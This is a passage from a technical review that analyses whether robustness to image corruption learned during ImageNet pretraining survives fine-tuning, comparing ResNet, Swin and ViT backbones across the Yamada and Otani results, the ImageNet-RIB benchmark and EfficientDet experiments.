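| ImageNet-C | 17.3 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| COCO | 26.5 | 23.6 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| ADE20K | 24.4 | 23.6 | 21.4 | 15.3 |

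DeepAug+ was by far the most robust classifier on ImageNet-C, but Swin-T had the smallest drop on both new tasks. Yamada and Otani take this as support for their hypothesis.

Swin-T's detector must have lost fewer AP points than Regular's, unless Regular's clean score was well below the usual figure. The relative drops alone don't show this, because the same loss is a smaller percentage of a higher clean score, and Yamada and Otani show the clean and corrupted scores only as bars, without numbers. If Regular scored 37.3 AP on clean COCO images, as the same kind of detector did for Michaelis and colleagues, its 26.5% drop was a loss of 9.9 AP. For the same loss to be an 18.1% drop, Swin-T would need a clean score of almost 55, but the chart of these results ends at 50.

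The next table gives each backbone's remaining advantage over Regular before and after the backbone's weights were free to move. All its values are arithmetic from the drops above, in percentage points, computed before rounding. The last two columns divide the change in advantage into two parts. With "fr" for frozen and "full" for full fine-tuning,

$$A_b^{\text{fr}}-A_b^{\text{full}}=\left(D_{\text{Regular}}^{\text{fr}}-D_{\text{Regular}}^{\text{full}}\right)+\left(D_b^{\text{full}}-D_b^{\text{fr}}\right).$$

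The first bracket is positive when Regular became more robust, and the second is positive when backbone $b$ became less robust.

| Task | Backbone | Advantage, frozen | Advantage, fully tuned | Lost through Regular's gain | Lost through its own decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ANT | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| | DeepAug+ | 11.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| | Swin-T | 8.0 | 8.4 | 2.8 | −3.2 |
| ADE20K | ANT | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
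| | DeepAug+ | 11.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| | Swin-T | 11.9 | 9.1 | 4.6 | −1.9 |

DeepAug+ kept about two fifths of its advantage on COCO and about a quarter on ADE20K. ANT kept about half on COCO and almost none on ADE20K. Both robust ResNets still had smaller drops than Regular on both tasks. Swin-T kept all of its advantage on COCO and about three quarters on ADE20K.

### How much of the loss was really a loss

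Much of the shrinkage in the robust models' advantage came from Regular's improvement. On ADE20K, that improvement accounts for more than half of the advantage that DeepAug+ lost. On COCO, it accounts for all of the advantage that ANT lost, since ANT's own drop was slightly smaller after full fine-tuning than before.

Regular's improvement may partly reflect the measure, which expresses the drop as a percentage of the clean score. Full fine-tuning usually raises the clean score, and Yamada and Otani acknowledge that freezing sacrifices clean performance, although they give no clean scores for the frozen runs. If the fully tuned Regular detector scored 37.3 AP on clean images and lost 9.9 under corruption, a frozen one that scored about 34 and lost the same 9.9 would have a drop of 29.3%. A rise of three or four AP on clean images could therefore produce Regular's whole gain on COCO without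 making it any better at resisting corruption.

A higher clean score should also have reduced the relative drop of DeepAug+, but the drop rose by 3.6 points on each task, which makes its decline more convincing. If full fine-tuning raised its clean score, DeepAug+ lost more points to corruption than it had with a frozen backbone. One would expect this if gradient updates had overwritten part of its learned robustness.

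Fine-tuning every weight would still often be the right choice for a detector. The corrupted score equals the clean score times one minus the relative drop. On corrupted COCO images, the DeepAug+ detector keeps 81.8% of its clean score with a frozen backbone and 78.2% after full fine-tuning. Freezing gives the better corrupted score only if its clean score is less than about 4.4% below that of full fine-tuning, because $0.782/0.818\approx0.956$. The threshold for ADE20K is the same.

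Michaelis and colleagues had already found a partial survival of this kind in 2019, using a different augmentation and all five severities. They trained Faster R-CNN detectors on clean images, starting from backbones with different ImageNet pretraining. The detector whose backbone was pretrained on both ordinary ImageNet images and copies restyled to look like paintings had a relative drop of 48.6% on COCO, 2.7 points smaller than the 51.3% drop with the ordinary backbone. On PASCAL VOC, the drops were 35.8% and 42.6%, a difference of 6.8 points.

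They also tested a version of this restyled backbone that was trained further on ordinary ImageNet images before being used in a detector. Its advantage was smaller, at 1.4 points on COCO and 4.0 on VOC. On VOC the corrupted score fell from 50.6 to 48.9, although the clean score rose by a point. On COCO the corrupted score did not fall, and the advantage shrank only because the clean score rose. Only the VOC result is therefore direct evidence that clean training reduces learned robustness.

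### Two values for the same Swin Transformer

Yamada and Otani report two different values for Swin-T's relative drop on ADE20K. It is 15.3% in the comparison with the ResNets and 20.1% in a later comparison of Swin Transformers of different sizes. They do not explain the difference. On COCO, the same two comparisons give similar values, 18.1% and 18.3%.

If Swin-T's drop on ADE20K is 20.1%, its lead over DeepAug+ falls from 6.1 points to 1.3, and its lead over Regular from 9.1 to 4.3. Its drop would also have risen from 17.2% to 20.1% during full fine-tuning, almost as large an increase as that of DeepAug+, and half of the evidence that Swin's robustness persists would be gone.

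Some evidence supports the higher value. Yamada and Otani write that larger Swin Transformers are generally more robust, and the exceptions they list all concern the largest model, Base. The next size up from Swin-T has a drop of 15.8% on ADE20K, so a drop of 15.3% for Swin-T would be an exception they don't list.

The supplement doesn't resolve the matter. Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned the models on ADE20K with PRIME, an augmentation method meant to reduce the drop. Swin-T's drop was 16.9% with PRIME, which is consistent with a drop of 20.1% without it. But Regular's drop was larger with PRIME (28.2%) than without it (24.4%), so the ADE20K figures from different parts of the paper may not be comparable.

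Yamada and Otani report one value for each model, with no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. Fine-tuning twice from the same weights gives slightly different networks, because the new head starts from random weights and the images come in random order. The corruptions are also random, and MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, which documents the toolbox's robustness test, warns that results may vary slightly for this reason. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether ANT's 0.8-point advantage on ADE20K is real. The 3.7-point gap between Swin-T and DeepAug+ on COCO is more credible, since the second COCO value for Swin-T hardly changes it.

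### How strong the corruptions were

The relative drops in Yamada and Otani's experiment are surprisingly small. Regular's was 26.5%. Michaelis and colleagues tested the same kind of detector, a Mask R-CNN with an ordinary ResNet-50, on the same COCO validation images with the same fifteen corruptions. Over all five severities, it fell from 37.3 AP to 18.7, a relative drop of 49.9%.

Clean performance is unlikely to be the cause. Yamada and Otani report both scores for one other ResNet-50 detector, whose backbone was pretrained with PRIME. It scored an ordinary 36.4 AP on clean images and 28.3 on corrupted ones, almost ten points above the 18.7 of the usual test.

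ImageNet-C has a similar discrepancy. Rusak and colleagues measured 39.2% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 76% on clean images. That is a relative drop of about 48%, while Yamada and Otani report a drop of 17.3%.

The most likely explanation is that they tested only mild corruptions, perhaps only the lowest severity. They used the software library that Michaelis and colleagues wrote for detection images. The usage example in PyPI's *imagecorruptions*, the library's page in the public Python package repository, uses severity 1 and then loops over all five severities. A separate package of the original functions, described in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, defaults to severity 1. If the detection library has the same default, leaving the setting unchanged would produce the mildest version of each corruption. This evidence is indirect, and the severities used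 in the study remain unknown.

If the corruptions were mild, the comparison between backbones is still fair because all four were tested on the same images. But it would be a poor guide to performance under heavy noise or thick snow, and it may understate the benefit of the augmentation methods. In Yamada and Otani's ImageNet-C test, ANT's relative drop was only 1.5 points smaller than Regular's. The difference is about 15 points for either version of ANT when calculated from the accuracies that Rusak and colleagues measured over all severities. A test that shows so little of ANT's benefit before transfer is a weak test of how much survives afterwards. Yamada and Otani found it noteworthy that Swin-T was slightly more robust than ANT on ImageNet-C, but that ranking might also change with stronger corruptions.

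### Different recipes for the two architectures

Yamada and Otani fine-tuned the ResNets and Swin-T differently. For the ResNet-50 detectors, they kept MMDetection's default settings, including stochastic gradient descent, but chose a learning rate of 0.04 after trying 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08. For ResNet-50 segmentation, they used MMSegmentation's defaults, with 80,000 training steps and images of 512 by 512 pixels. For Swin-T, on both tasks, they used the settings from the paper that introduced the Swin Transformer, but they do not list those settings.

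MMDetection's documented example supplies some missing details of the ResNet recipe. Training runs for 12 epochs, and the learning rate falls to a tenth after epoch 8 and again after epoch 11. Every image is scaled to fit within 1333 by 800 pixels, and half of them are mirrored. Yamada and Otani probably also trained for 12 epochs, but they cite the toolbox's files only for the model and the dataset, not for the schedule.

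Optimiser, training length and image scaling could therefore all differ between the two architectures, and each could affect robustness. The same documentation describes an option that varies the height or width of training images between 640 and 800 pixels. This trains a network on the same object at several sizes and levels of detail, which might help it with blurred or pixelated images. If only Swin-T was trained this way, some of its robustness could come from the training settings rather than the architecture. Also training the ResNet-50s with Swin's settings would have separated the effect of architecture from that of training.

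Yamada and Otani used the same recipe for all four backbones only on CIFAR-10, an image classification task, where Swin-T had the largest relative drop. So no experiment in the study shows Swin-T ahead after full fine-tuning under equal conditions. This doesn't prove that the recipe caused Swin-T's lead in detection, because CIFAR-10's tiny images differ from COCO's in many other ways.

In the frozen runs, Swin-T's fine-tuning recipe could affect only the head, yet Swin-T was still clearly more robust than Regular, by 8.0 points on COCO and 11.9 on ADE20K. The recipe is therefore unlikely to explain all of Swin-T's advantage over Regular. The same reasoning doesn't apply to its lead over DeepAug+, because on COCO that lead appeared only when the whole network was trained.

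The learning rate may also have put the robust ResNets at a disadvantage. It was 0.04, twice the 0.02 in MMDetection's example, and larger steps tend to move weights further from their pretrained values. Yamada and Otani do not say which score they optimized in their search. If it was the clean score, as is usual, robustness played no part in the search.

By default, MMDetection freezes the first stage and the batch-normalisation statistics. This would have helped ANT and DeepAug+, so it cannot explain why Swin-T did better. The same default appears in *Config System*, the documentation of an earlier version, so the freeze probably applied whichever version Yamada and Otani used.

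If the early layers were not frozen in the segmentation runs, the freeze in the detection runs might explain why ANT behaved so differently on the two tasks. ANT's drop stayed the same on COCO and rose by 3.5 points on ADE20K. Early filters respond to fine patterns of neighbouring pixels and plausibly provide some of ANT's tolerance of noise. Breaking down the fully tuned results by corruption group would help to test this, since changes to the early filters should mostly reduce robustness to noise, but Yamada and Otani give only the average over all fifteen corruptions for these runs.

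### Larger Swin Transformers

Yamada and Otani also compared three sizes of Swin Transformer, Tiny (Swin-T), Small and Base, to test whether larger models keep more robustness after full fine-tuning. On ADE20K they included two more versions of Base pre-trained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual thousand-category ImageNet-1k. The COCO columns show the relative drop separately for boxes and for object outlines.

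| Swin model | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining data | Input size (pixels) | ADE20K drop (%) | COCO boxes (%) | COCO outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Small | 50 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| Base | 88 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 17.3 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Base | 88 | ImageNet-22k | 224 | 13.0 | – | – |
| Base | 88 | ImageNet-22k | 384 | 11.8 | – | – |

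Going from Tiny to Small reduced the drop on all three measures, though by little more than a point on COCO. Going from Small to Base increased it slightly when both were pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their clean scores were similar. Yamada and Otani suggest that a network of Base's size needs more pretraining data. The two versions pretrained on ImageNet-22k support this, since both had smaller drops than Small. The last version also uses larger input images and attention windows, so its extra 1.2 points cannot be attributed to data.

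The two Base models with 224-pixel inputs are a useful test of the original hypothesis because they have the same architecture, parameter count and window size but different pretraining data. After full fine-tuning on ADE20K, their relative drops were 17.3% and 13.0%. Their shared architecture cannot explain this 4.3-point difference. If the fine-tuning was also the same, the difference must come from the pretrained weights, which means that some robustness stored in those weights survived training that could change all of them. A higher clean score may explain part of the difference, but it would have to be a third higher to explain all of it.

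This difference is larger than the 3.7 points between Swin-T and DeepAug+ on COCO. It comes from a single comparison on the task with the less reliable figures, but it makes Swin-T's lead harder to attribute to architecture alone, since Swin-T also started from pretrained weights.

Yamada and Otani qualify their claim about architecture by noting that they compared only ResNet and Swin. They also did not aim for the best possible performance on the new tasks. Comparing one convolutional design with one transformer can't show whether the Swin Transformer's attention, its division into patches or something else in its design helps.

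## Image classification: CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet-RIB benchmark

Swin-T had the smallest relative drop on detection and segmentation but the largest on CIFAR-10, the study's third task. Classification is closer to what the networks learned on ImageNet than detection or segmentation is, so one might expect robustness to transfer more easily to CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10: the ordinary network does best

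After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, Regular lost 5.4% of its clean accuracy under the fifteen corruptions. DeepAug+ lost 6.7%, ANT 7.0% and Swin-T 7.3%. These losses were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points larger than Regular's, so none of the three kept an advantage over it.

Yamada and Otani conclude that ImageNet robustness is harder to transfer to another classification task than to detection or segmentation, and they suspect that augmentation methods overfit to ImageNet benchmarks. They don't discuss why Swin-T came last, although that result counts against the other half of their hypothesis. If Swin-T's robustness came from its architecture, it should have kept some advantage on CIFAR-10 too.

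The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning overwrites learned robustness. Overwriting can explain why ANT and DeepAug+ lost their lead, but not why they became less robust than Regular, since a network that had lost all its learned robustness should be about as robust as Regular. Yamada and Otani report no frozen-backbone runs on CIFAR-10, so the advantage may have been missing before fine-tuning changed any backbone weights.

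Yamada and Otani trained all four networks with the same settings, following recommendations by Salman and colleagues. They used a batch size of 64, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, which they divided by 10 every 50 epochs. They don't report the total number of epochs or the input image size.

A shared recipe removes the confound in the detection results, but it may not suit every network equally. Transformers are usually trained with AdamW, a different optimiser, and at lower learning rates. The recipe also gave the robust ResNets' weights ample opportunity to change. ANT acquired its robustness at a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the rate here, and with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the first 50 epochs amount to about 39,000 steps at the full rate.

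Image size could also matter. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while these networks were trained on ImageNet images of about 224 by 224. At that smaller size, Swin-T would divide an image into only 8 by 8 patches, barely more than one of its 7-by-7 attention windows. Enlarging the images to 224 by 224 would avoid this, but each original pixel would become a block seven pixels wide. Noise added before the enlargement would therefore become much coarser than ANT's training noise.

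The differences are also small, and all four networks are fairly close to maximum accuracy. If Regular had a clean accuracy of 95% and Swin-T 97%, relative drops of 5.4% and 7.3% would leave both at 89.9% on corrupted images. A clean lead of two points would therefore make Swin-T as good as Regular under corruption, but the published bar chart gives no numbers to confirm whether it has that lead. If both had a clean accuracy of 96%, Regular would misclassify 9.2% of corrupted images and Swin-T 11.0%, a nontrivial increase of about a fifth. With one run per network, the 0.3-point gap between ANT and Swin-T means little.

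Yamada and Otani did not test any of these explanations on CIFAR-10. They did vary the learning rate on COCO and ADE20K, where lower rates gave smaller relative drops but worse clean scores.

### How ImageNet-RIB measures a change in robustness

A larger study of classifiers gives a better view of how much pretraining matters. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, introduced ImageNet-RIB, short for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. It uses eight datasets that contain ImageNet's categories but differ from its ordinary photographs:

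- ImageNet-V2: new photographs, collected to resemble the originals.
- ImageNet-A: photographs selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.
- ImageNet-R: the renditions on which Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeepAugment.
- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches.
- ObjectNet: objects in unusual poses, places and views.
- ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing: ImageNet's validation photographs, restyled by software.
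- ImageNet-C: the same validation photographs, corrupted.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a network on one of the eight datasets, then test it on the other seven. They repeat this until each dataset has served once for fine-tuning. Write $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ for the pretrained network's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ for its accuracy on $j$ after fine-tuning on dataset $i$. With $n=8$, the robustness improvement and its mean are

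$$\mathrm{RI}_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right),\qquad \mathrm{mRI}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{RI}_i .$$

The score is positive if fine-tuning on one unusual dataset made the network more accurate on the others, and negative if it made the network less accurate. Unlike the relative drop, the score is measured in absolute accuracy points.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-V2. ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized version of the original Vision Transformer that divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its accuracy rose from 15.0% to 25.2% on ImageNet-A and from 38.0% to 41.9% on ImageNet-R, but fell from 66.2% to 64.7% on ImageNet-Cartoon. Average accuracy across all seven test sets rose by 2.9 points. About half of that gain came from ImageNet-A, while accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by only about a point.

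Every network in the main comparison had finished its pretraining on ordinary ImageNet and kept its thousand-category classifier. Fine-tuning lasted 10 epochs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate that gradually decayed from 0.001. This is much gentler than the CIFAR-10 recipe, and the network doesn't have to learn new labels. ImageNet-RIB therefore measures how well a network retains its existing abilities, whereas Yamada and Otani measured robustness on a new task.

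### One architecture, very different losses

With plain full fine-tuning, the mean score of ViT-B/16 depended heavily on its pretraining. It was +1.3 after pretraining on ImageNet-1K with AugReg, a recipe of data augmentation and regularisation for Vision Transformers, and −5.5 after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K, also with AugReg. It was −38.1 when pretraining began on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. All three networks had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the differences.

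These scores hardly vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues repeated each of the three experiments with three random seeds and found standard errors of at most 0.1 for plain fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network was less accurate than the ImageNet-1K network, so its higher starting accuracy alone does not explain its larger drop. Its average accuracy over the eight datasets, calculated from the published figures, fell from 61.5% to 23.4%, while the ImageNet-1K network's rose from 42.7% to 44.0%.

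Hwang and colleagues also compared CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions, and found the same pattern. All used ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches, and were pretrained on versions of LAION. The mean score was −7.3 with 100 million pretraining images, −23.8 with 400 million and −33.0 with two billion.

A LAION-2B model collapsed after fine-tuning on a few ImageNet images per class, but did better with more. Lower learning rates made the collapse less severe but didn't prevent it. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the ImageNet-21K network with AugReg learned the new data faster and lost much less. Hwang and colleagues found unusually large changes in the early layers of the networks pretrained on web images, but they say the mechanism remains unclear.

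Architecture can still affect how much robustness a network loses. The convolutional ConvNeXt-Base scored −16.9 after CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B, while ViT-B/16, pretrained on the same dataset, scored −37.4. The convolutional network lost less, which is the opposite of what the Swin results suggest. The two networks may have differed in other details of pretraining, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

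ResNet-50, with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, scored −5.2, compared with +1.3 for ViT-B/16, but ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters and a different pretraining recipe. ViT-S/16, which is close to ResNet-50 in size, scored −3.2 with ImageNet-1K and AugReg. Most of ResNet-50's loss came from two of the eight runs, −22.4 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-Drawing and −10.7 after ImageNet-Sketch, while the other six averaged −1.4.

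### The results for corruptions alone

The mean score mixes corruptions with sketches, odd viewpoints and other changes. Three of the datasets, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing, also derive from the same validation photographs. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-1K version of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, the score was +5.9, the best of the model's eight runs. Accuracy rose by 26 points on ImageNet-Cartoon and 31 on ImageNet-Drawing, because the network had already seen the test photographs in corrupted form, but it fell on all five datasets with independent images. Without this run, the model's mean score would be +0.6 instead of +1.3.

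The appendix reports ImageNet-C accuracy separately, so relative drops can be calculated. The table covers five versions of ViT-B/16. "SAM" is sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method that searches for weights where the loss stays low under small changes to them. The values after the arrows are averages over the five fine-tuning datasets with independent images. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the original ImageNet validation photographs.

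| Pretraining of ViT-B/16 | Mean score | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | +1.3 | 79.2 → 74.2 | 56.0 → about 54 | 29.3 → about 28 |
| ImageNet-1K, SAM | +2.5 | 80.2 → 78.0 | 54.6 → 54.0 | 31.9 → 30.8 |
| ImageNet-21K | −0.1 | 81.8 → 78.5 | 58.3 → 54.9 | 28.7 → 30.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | −5.5 | 84.5 → 76.4 | 66.5 → 57.2 | 21.3 → 25.1 |
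| LAION-2B | −38.1 | 85.5 → 40.7 | 63.0 → 15.5 | 26.3 → 61.8 |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell in every row, including the two with positive mean scores. But for the two ImageNet-1K networks, clean accuracy fell at least as fast, so the relative drop from clean to corrupted accuracy became slightly smaller. These networks became somewhat worse at recognising ImageNet's categories in general, but not more sensitive to corruption.

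Some of that general loss is unsurprising, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A network fine-tuned on either can lose accuracy on the other 800, whether or not the images are corrupted. The relative drop partly corrects for this.

The LAION-2B network lost both kinds of ability. Hwang and colleagues separated them more clearly in another experiment, in which they fine-tuned the networks on the clean ImageNet validation photographs from which ImageNet-C is made. After fine-tuning, the LAION-2B network recognised 99.9% of the clean photographs, but its accuracy on the corrupted copies fell from 63.0% to 41.8%. The ImageNet-21K network with AugReg also reached 99.9% on the clean photographs, and its accuracy on the corrupted copies rose from 66.5% to 69.7%. That rise may only reflect having seen the photographs, but the LAION-2B network had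 seen them too and still got worse on the corrupted copies. Fine-tuning on clean images can therefore greatly reduce a network's robustness to corruption even when it recognises the clean versions almost perfectly.

### An advantage from augmentation that survived

Two rows of the table nearly repeat Yamada and Otani's comparison. Both networks are ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but only one used AugReg. AugReg's brightness and contrast changes overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, as Hwang and colleagues point out. The comparison is imperfect because the two pretraining recipes may differ in more than augmentation.

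Before fine-tuning, the AugReg network's relative drop was 7.4 points smaller than the other network's. Afterwards it was 5.0 points smaller, so about two thirds of the advantage remained. The AugReg network's lead in accuracy on ImageNet-C shrank more, from 8.2 points to 2.3, because that network also lost more clean accuracy.

The fairest comparison is probably the run on ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs and covers all thousand categories. After this run, the two networks were almost equal on clean images, at 81.7% without AugReg and 81.3% with it. On corrupted images, they scored 58.5% without AugReg and 64.4% with it. Their relative drops were 28.4% and 20.8%, so AugReg's advantage in relative drop was 7.6 points and had not shrunk.

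This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness from augmentation disappears whenever every weight can change. It also makes the CIFAR-10 result less likely to be a general rule about classification. The obvious differences are the lower learning rate, shorter training, larger images and unchanged labels, but neither study shows which mattered. The ImageNet-C test was also probably more demanding than Yamada and Otani's, since it included all five severities.

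### Nine ways to fine-tune, eight of them in one table

Hwang and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with eight alternatives. One of them, visual prompting, learns a change to the input image instead of the network, and it lowered the mean score of every network below by 4.5 points or more. The others work as follows:

- Linear probing is fixed-feature transfer: only the final layer trains.
- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices in the attention layers.
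- EWC penalises changes to the weights that seem most important for what the network already knows.
- LwF penalises changes in the network's original outputs on the new images.
- LP-FT trains the final layer first and then the whole network.
- WiSE-FT averages the weights of the pretrained and the fine-tuned network.
- Four-way averaging does the same with the pretrained network and the results of plain fine-tuning, EWC and LwF.

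The first four numeric columns are mean scores. The last is the LAION-2B network's accuracy on ImageNet-C after fine-tuning, averaged over the same five fine-tuning datasets. Its accuracy was 63.0% before fine-tuning.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1K, AugReg | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K, AugReg | ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | ResNet-50 | LAION-2B on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 | −5.2 | 15.5 |
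| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −11.2 | 61.6 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | – | about 61 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 | −8.9 | 47.9 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 | −5.8 | 19.8 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 | −5.1 | 16.8 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 | +1.2 | 36.3 |
| Four-way averaging | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 | −0.5 | 40.3 |

For the LAION-2B network, the methods that keep the weights close to their pretrained values preserved the most robustness. Linear probing and LoRA lost almost no accuracy on corrupted images, and EWC kept about three quarters of the original accuracy. LwF, which constrains the outputs but lets the weights change, helped little. These results fit the claim that fine-tuning overwrites robustness stored in the weights. WiSE-FT normally averages the pretrained and fine-tuned networks in equal proportions. When Hwang and colleagues raised the pretrained LAION-2B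 network's share to 90%, the mean score improved from −21.6 to −2.4, although they chose that share using the test results.

The ImageNet-21K network with AugReg had less robustness to recover. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 57.2% after plain fine-tuning, about 61% after LP-FT and between 63% and 67% with each of the other methods in the table. LoRA kept about 67%, although its mean score was −2.1. The mean is negative only because the run on ImageNet-C itself failed, scoring −27.4, while the other seven runs all had positive scores.

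A good score can also mean that a network learned very little. After plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-R, the ImageNet-1K version of ViT-B/16 recognised 98.4% of its training images. With WiSE-FT it recognised 71.2%, and with LoRA only 41.8%, barely above the 38.0% it recognised before fine-tuning. LwF learned more than either, reaching 97.3% on ImageNet-R with a mean score of +3.1. Accuracy on training images overstates how well the networks would do on new renditions.

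ResNet-50's result with linear probing is strange because its backbone weights were frozen, yet its mean score of −11.2 was the worst in its column. After linear probing on ImageNet-Sketch, its accuracy on sketches had risen only from 28.4% to 32.9%, while its average accuracy on the other seven datasets had fallen by 37 points. Such a small amount of learning in the final layer is very unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

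Hwang and colleagues don't explain this. A likely cause is batch normalisation, whose running statistics can keep adapting to the new images even when all the backbone's weights are frozen. Statistics gathered from sketches would rescale the features of photographs badly. Vision Transformers use normalisation without running statistics, and linear probing on sketches did them little or no harm. If this is right, part of ResNet-50's loss under plain fine-tuning has the same cause, because its two worst runs were also on sketches and drawings. MMDetection freezes these statistics by default, which would have protected Yamada and Otani's detectors from this problem.

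## Detectors built on AdvProp, Noisy Student and adversarially trained backbones

Hwang and colleagues found that classifiers with the same architecture could lose very different amounts of robustness depending on their pretraining. In similar comparisons of detectors, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same detectors from three kinds of ImageNet backbone, and Yamada and Otani fine-tuned adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The architecture is fixed in each comparison, so a consistent difference between the detectors must come from the pretrained weights.

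### AdvProp and Noisy Student

An adversarial image looks almost unchanged to a person but contains a small alteration computed to raise a particular network's loss. Training on such images usually lowers accuracy on clean ones. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation was partly responsible. It rescales features by the mean and variance of the current batch, and these differ between clean and adversarial images, so statistics from a mixed batch fit neither. Their method, AdvProp, gives the adversarial images their own auxiliary batch-normalisation layers and shares all other weights $\theta$ between the two kinds of image:

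$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L_{\text{main}}(x,y;\theta)+\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L_{\text{aux}}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The subscripts show which batch-normalisation layers the network uses. The constraint limits the change to each pixel value to $\epsilon$, between 1 and 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers after training, so the final network has the same operations as an ordinary one. Xie and colleagues tested it on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that run from the small B0 to the large B7. AdvProp lowered the mCE of B5 from 62.3 to 56.2 and that of B2 from 64.1 to 61.4.

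*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Noisy Student, which also adds new photographs. A teacher network trains on ImageNet and then labels images from a collection of about 300 million. A student network, at least as large, trains on ImageNet and the images the teacher labelled confidently. The teacher labels clean images, but the student must reproduce those labels from altered copies while random parts of its network are switched off. The student can then become the teacher for another round. After three rounds, the very large EfficientNet-L2 had an mCE of 28.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training. The smaller EfficientNets had only one round, with a teacher of the same size, and gained about 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

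### Three hundred epochs on COCO

Chen and colleagues built two sizes of the EfficientDet detector, D2 with a B2 backbone and D5 with a B5 backbone. They started each size from an ordinary backbone, an AdvProp backbone and a Noisy Student backbone, and fine-tuned all six detectors on COCO for up to 300 epochs to make sure that training had converged.

The detectors with AdvProp and Noisy Student backbones performed about as well as those with ordinary backbones on clean COCO images, and sometimes worse. Chen and colleagues report a similar result for COCO-C, where each score is an average over all corruptions and severities. In the paper's main experiments, the ordinary D2 scored 43.5 AP on clean images and 26.7 on COCO-C, a relative drop of about 39%. The ordinary D5 dropped by about the same proportion, from 51.3 to 31.4.

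Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not preserve the gains from pretraining, which fits the idea that fine-tuning overwrites learned robustness. Their remedy, Det-AdvProp, moves the adversarial images to the fine-tuning stage. They trained their detectors for 300 epochs on COCO's 118,000 training images, or about 138,000 gradient steps at their usual batch size of 256. That is 25 times as many epochs as the standard MMDetection schedule of 12.

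ImageNet pretraining still affected the detectors' accuracy after 300 epochs of training, although the additional robustness of AdvProp did not clearly survive. Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary detectors from random weights with otherwise identical settings. On clean images, D2 scored 38.2 AP and D5 scored 46.5, about five points less than with a pretrained backbone.

Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to train on clean and adversarial images at once because they suspected that a final stage of clean training partly overrides what a network has learned from adversarial images. In an earlier attempt, they had trained EfficientNet-B3 on adversarial images alone and then fine-tuned it on clean ones. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on clean images from 78.2% to 81.5%, but ordinary training reached 81.7%. This is only indirect evidence of overriding, since the experiment compared clean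 accuracies. Fine-tuning an AdvProp backbone on clean COCO images again puts clean training last, the order they had tried to avoid.

The advantage may also have been useless for detection from the start. Chen and colleagues did not train detectors on frozen backbones, so their experiment cannot show whether fine-tuning erased the robustness or the robustness never helped with detection. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2019) found that heavy augmentation can make a backbone a worse starting point for a detector. The study pretrained ResNet-50s with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image operations. Both methods raised ImageNet accuracy by about a point. But after fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC, detectors scored 67.4 with the Mixup backbone and 70.5 with the AutoAugment backbone, compared with 72.0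 with an ordinary backbone.

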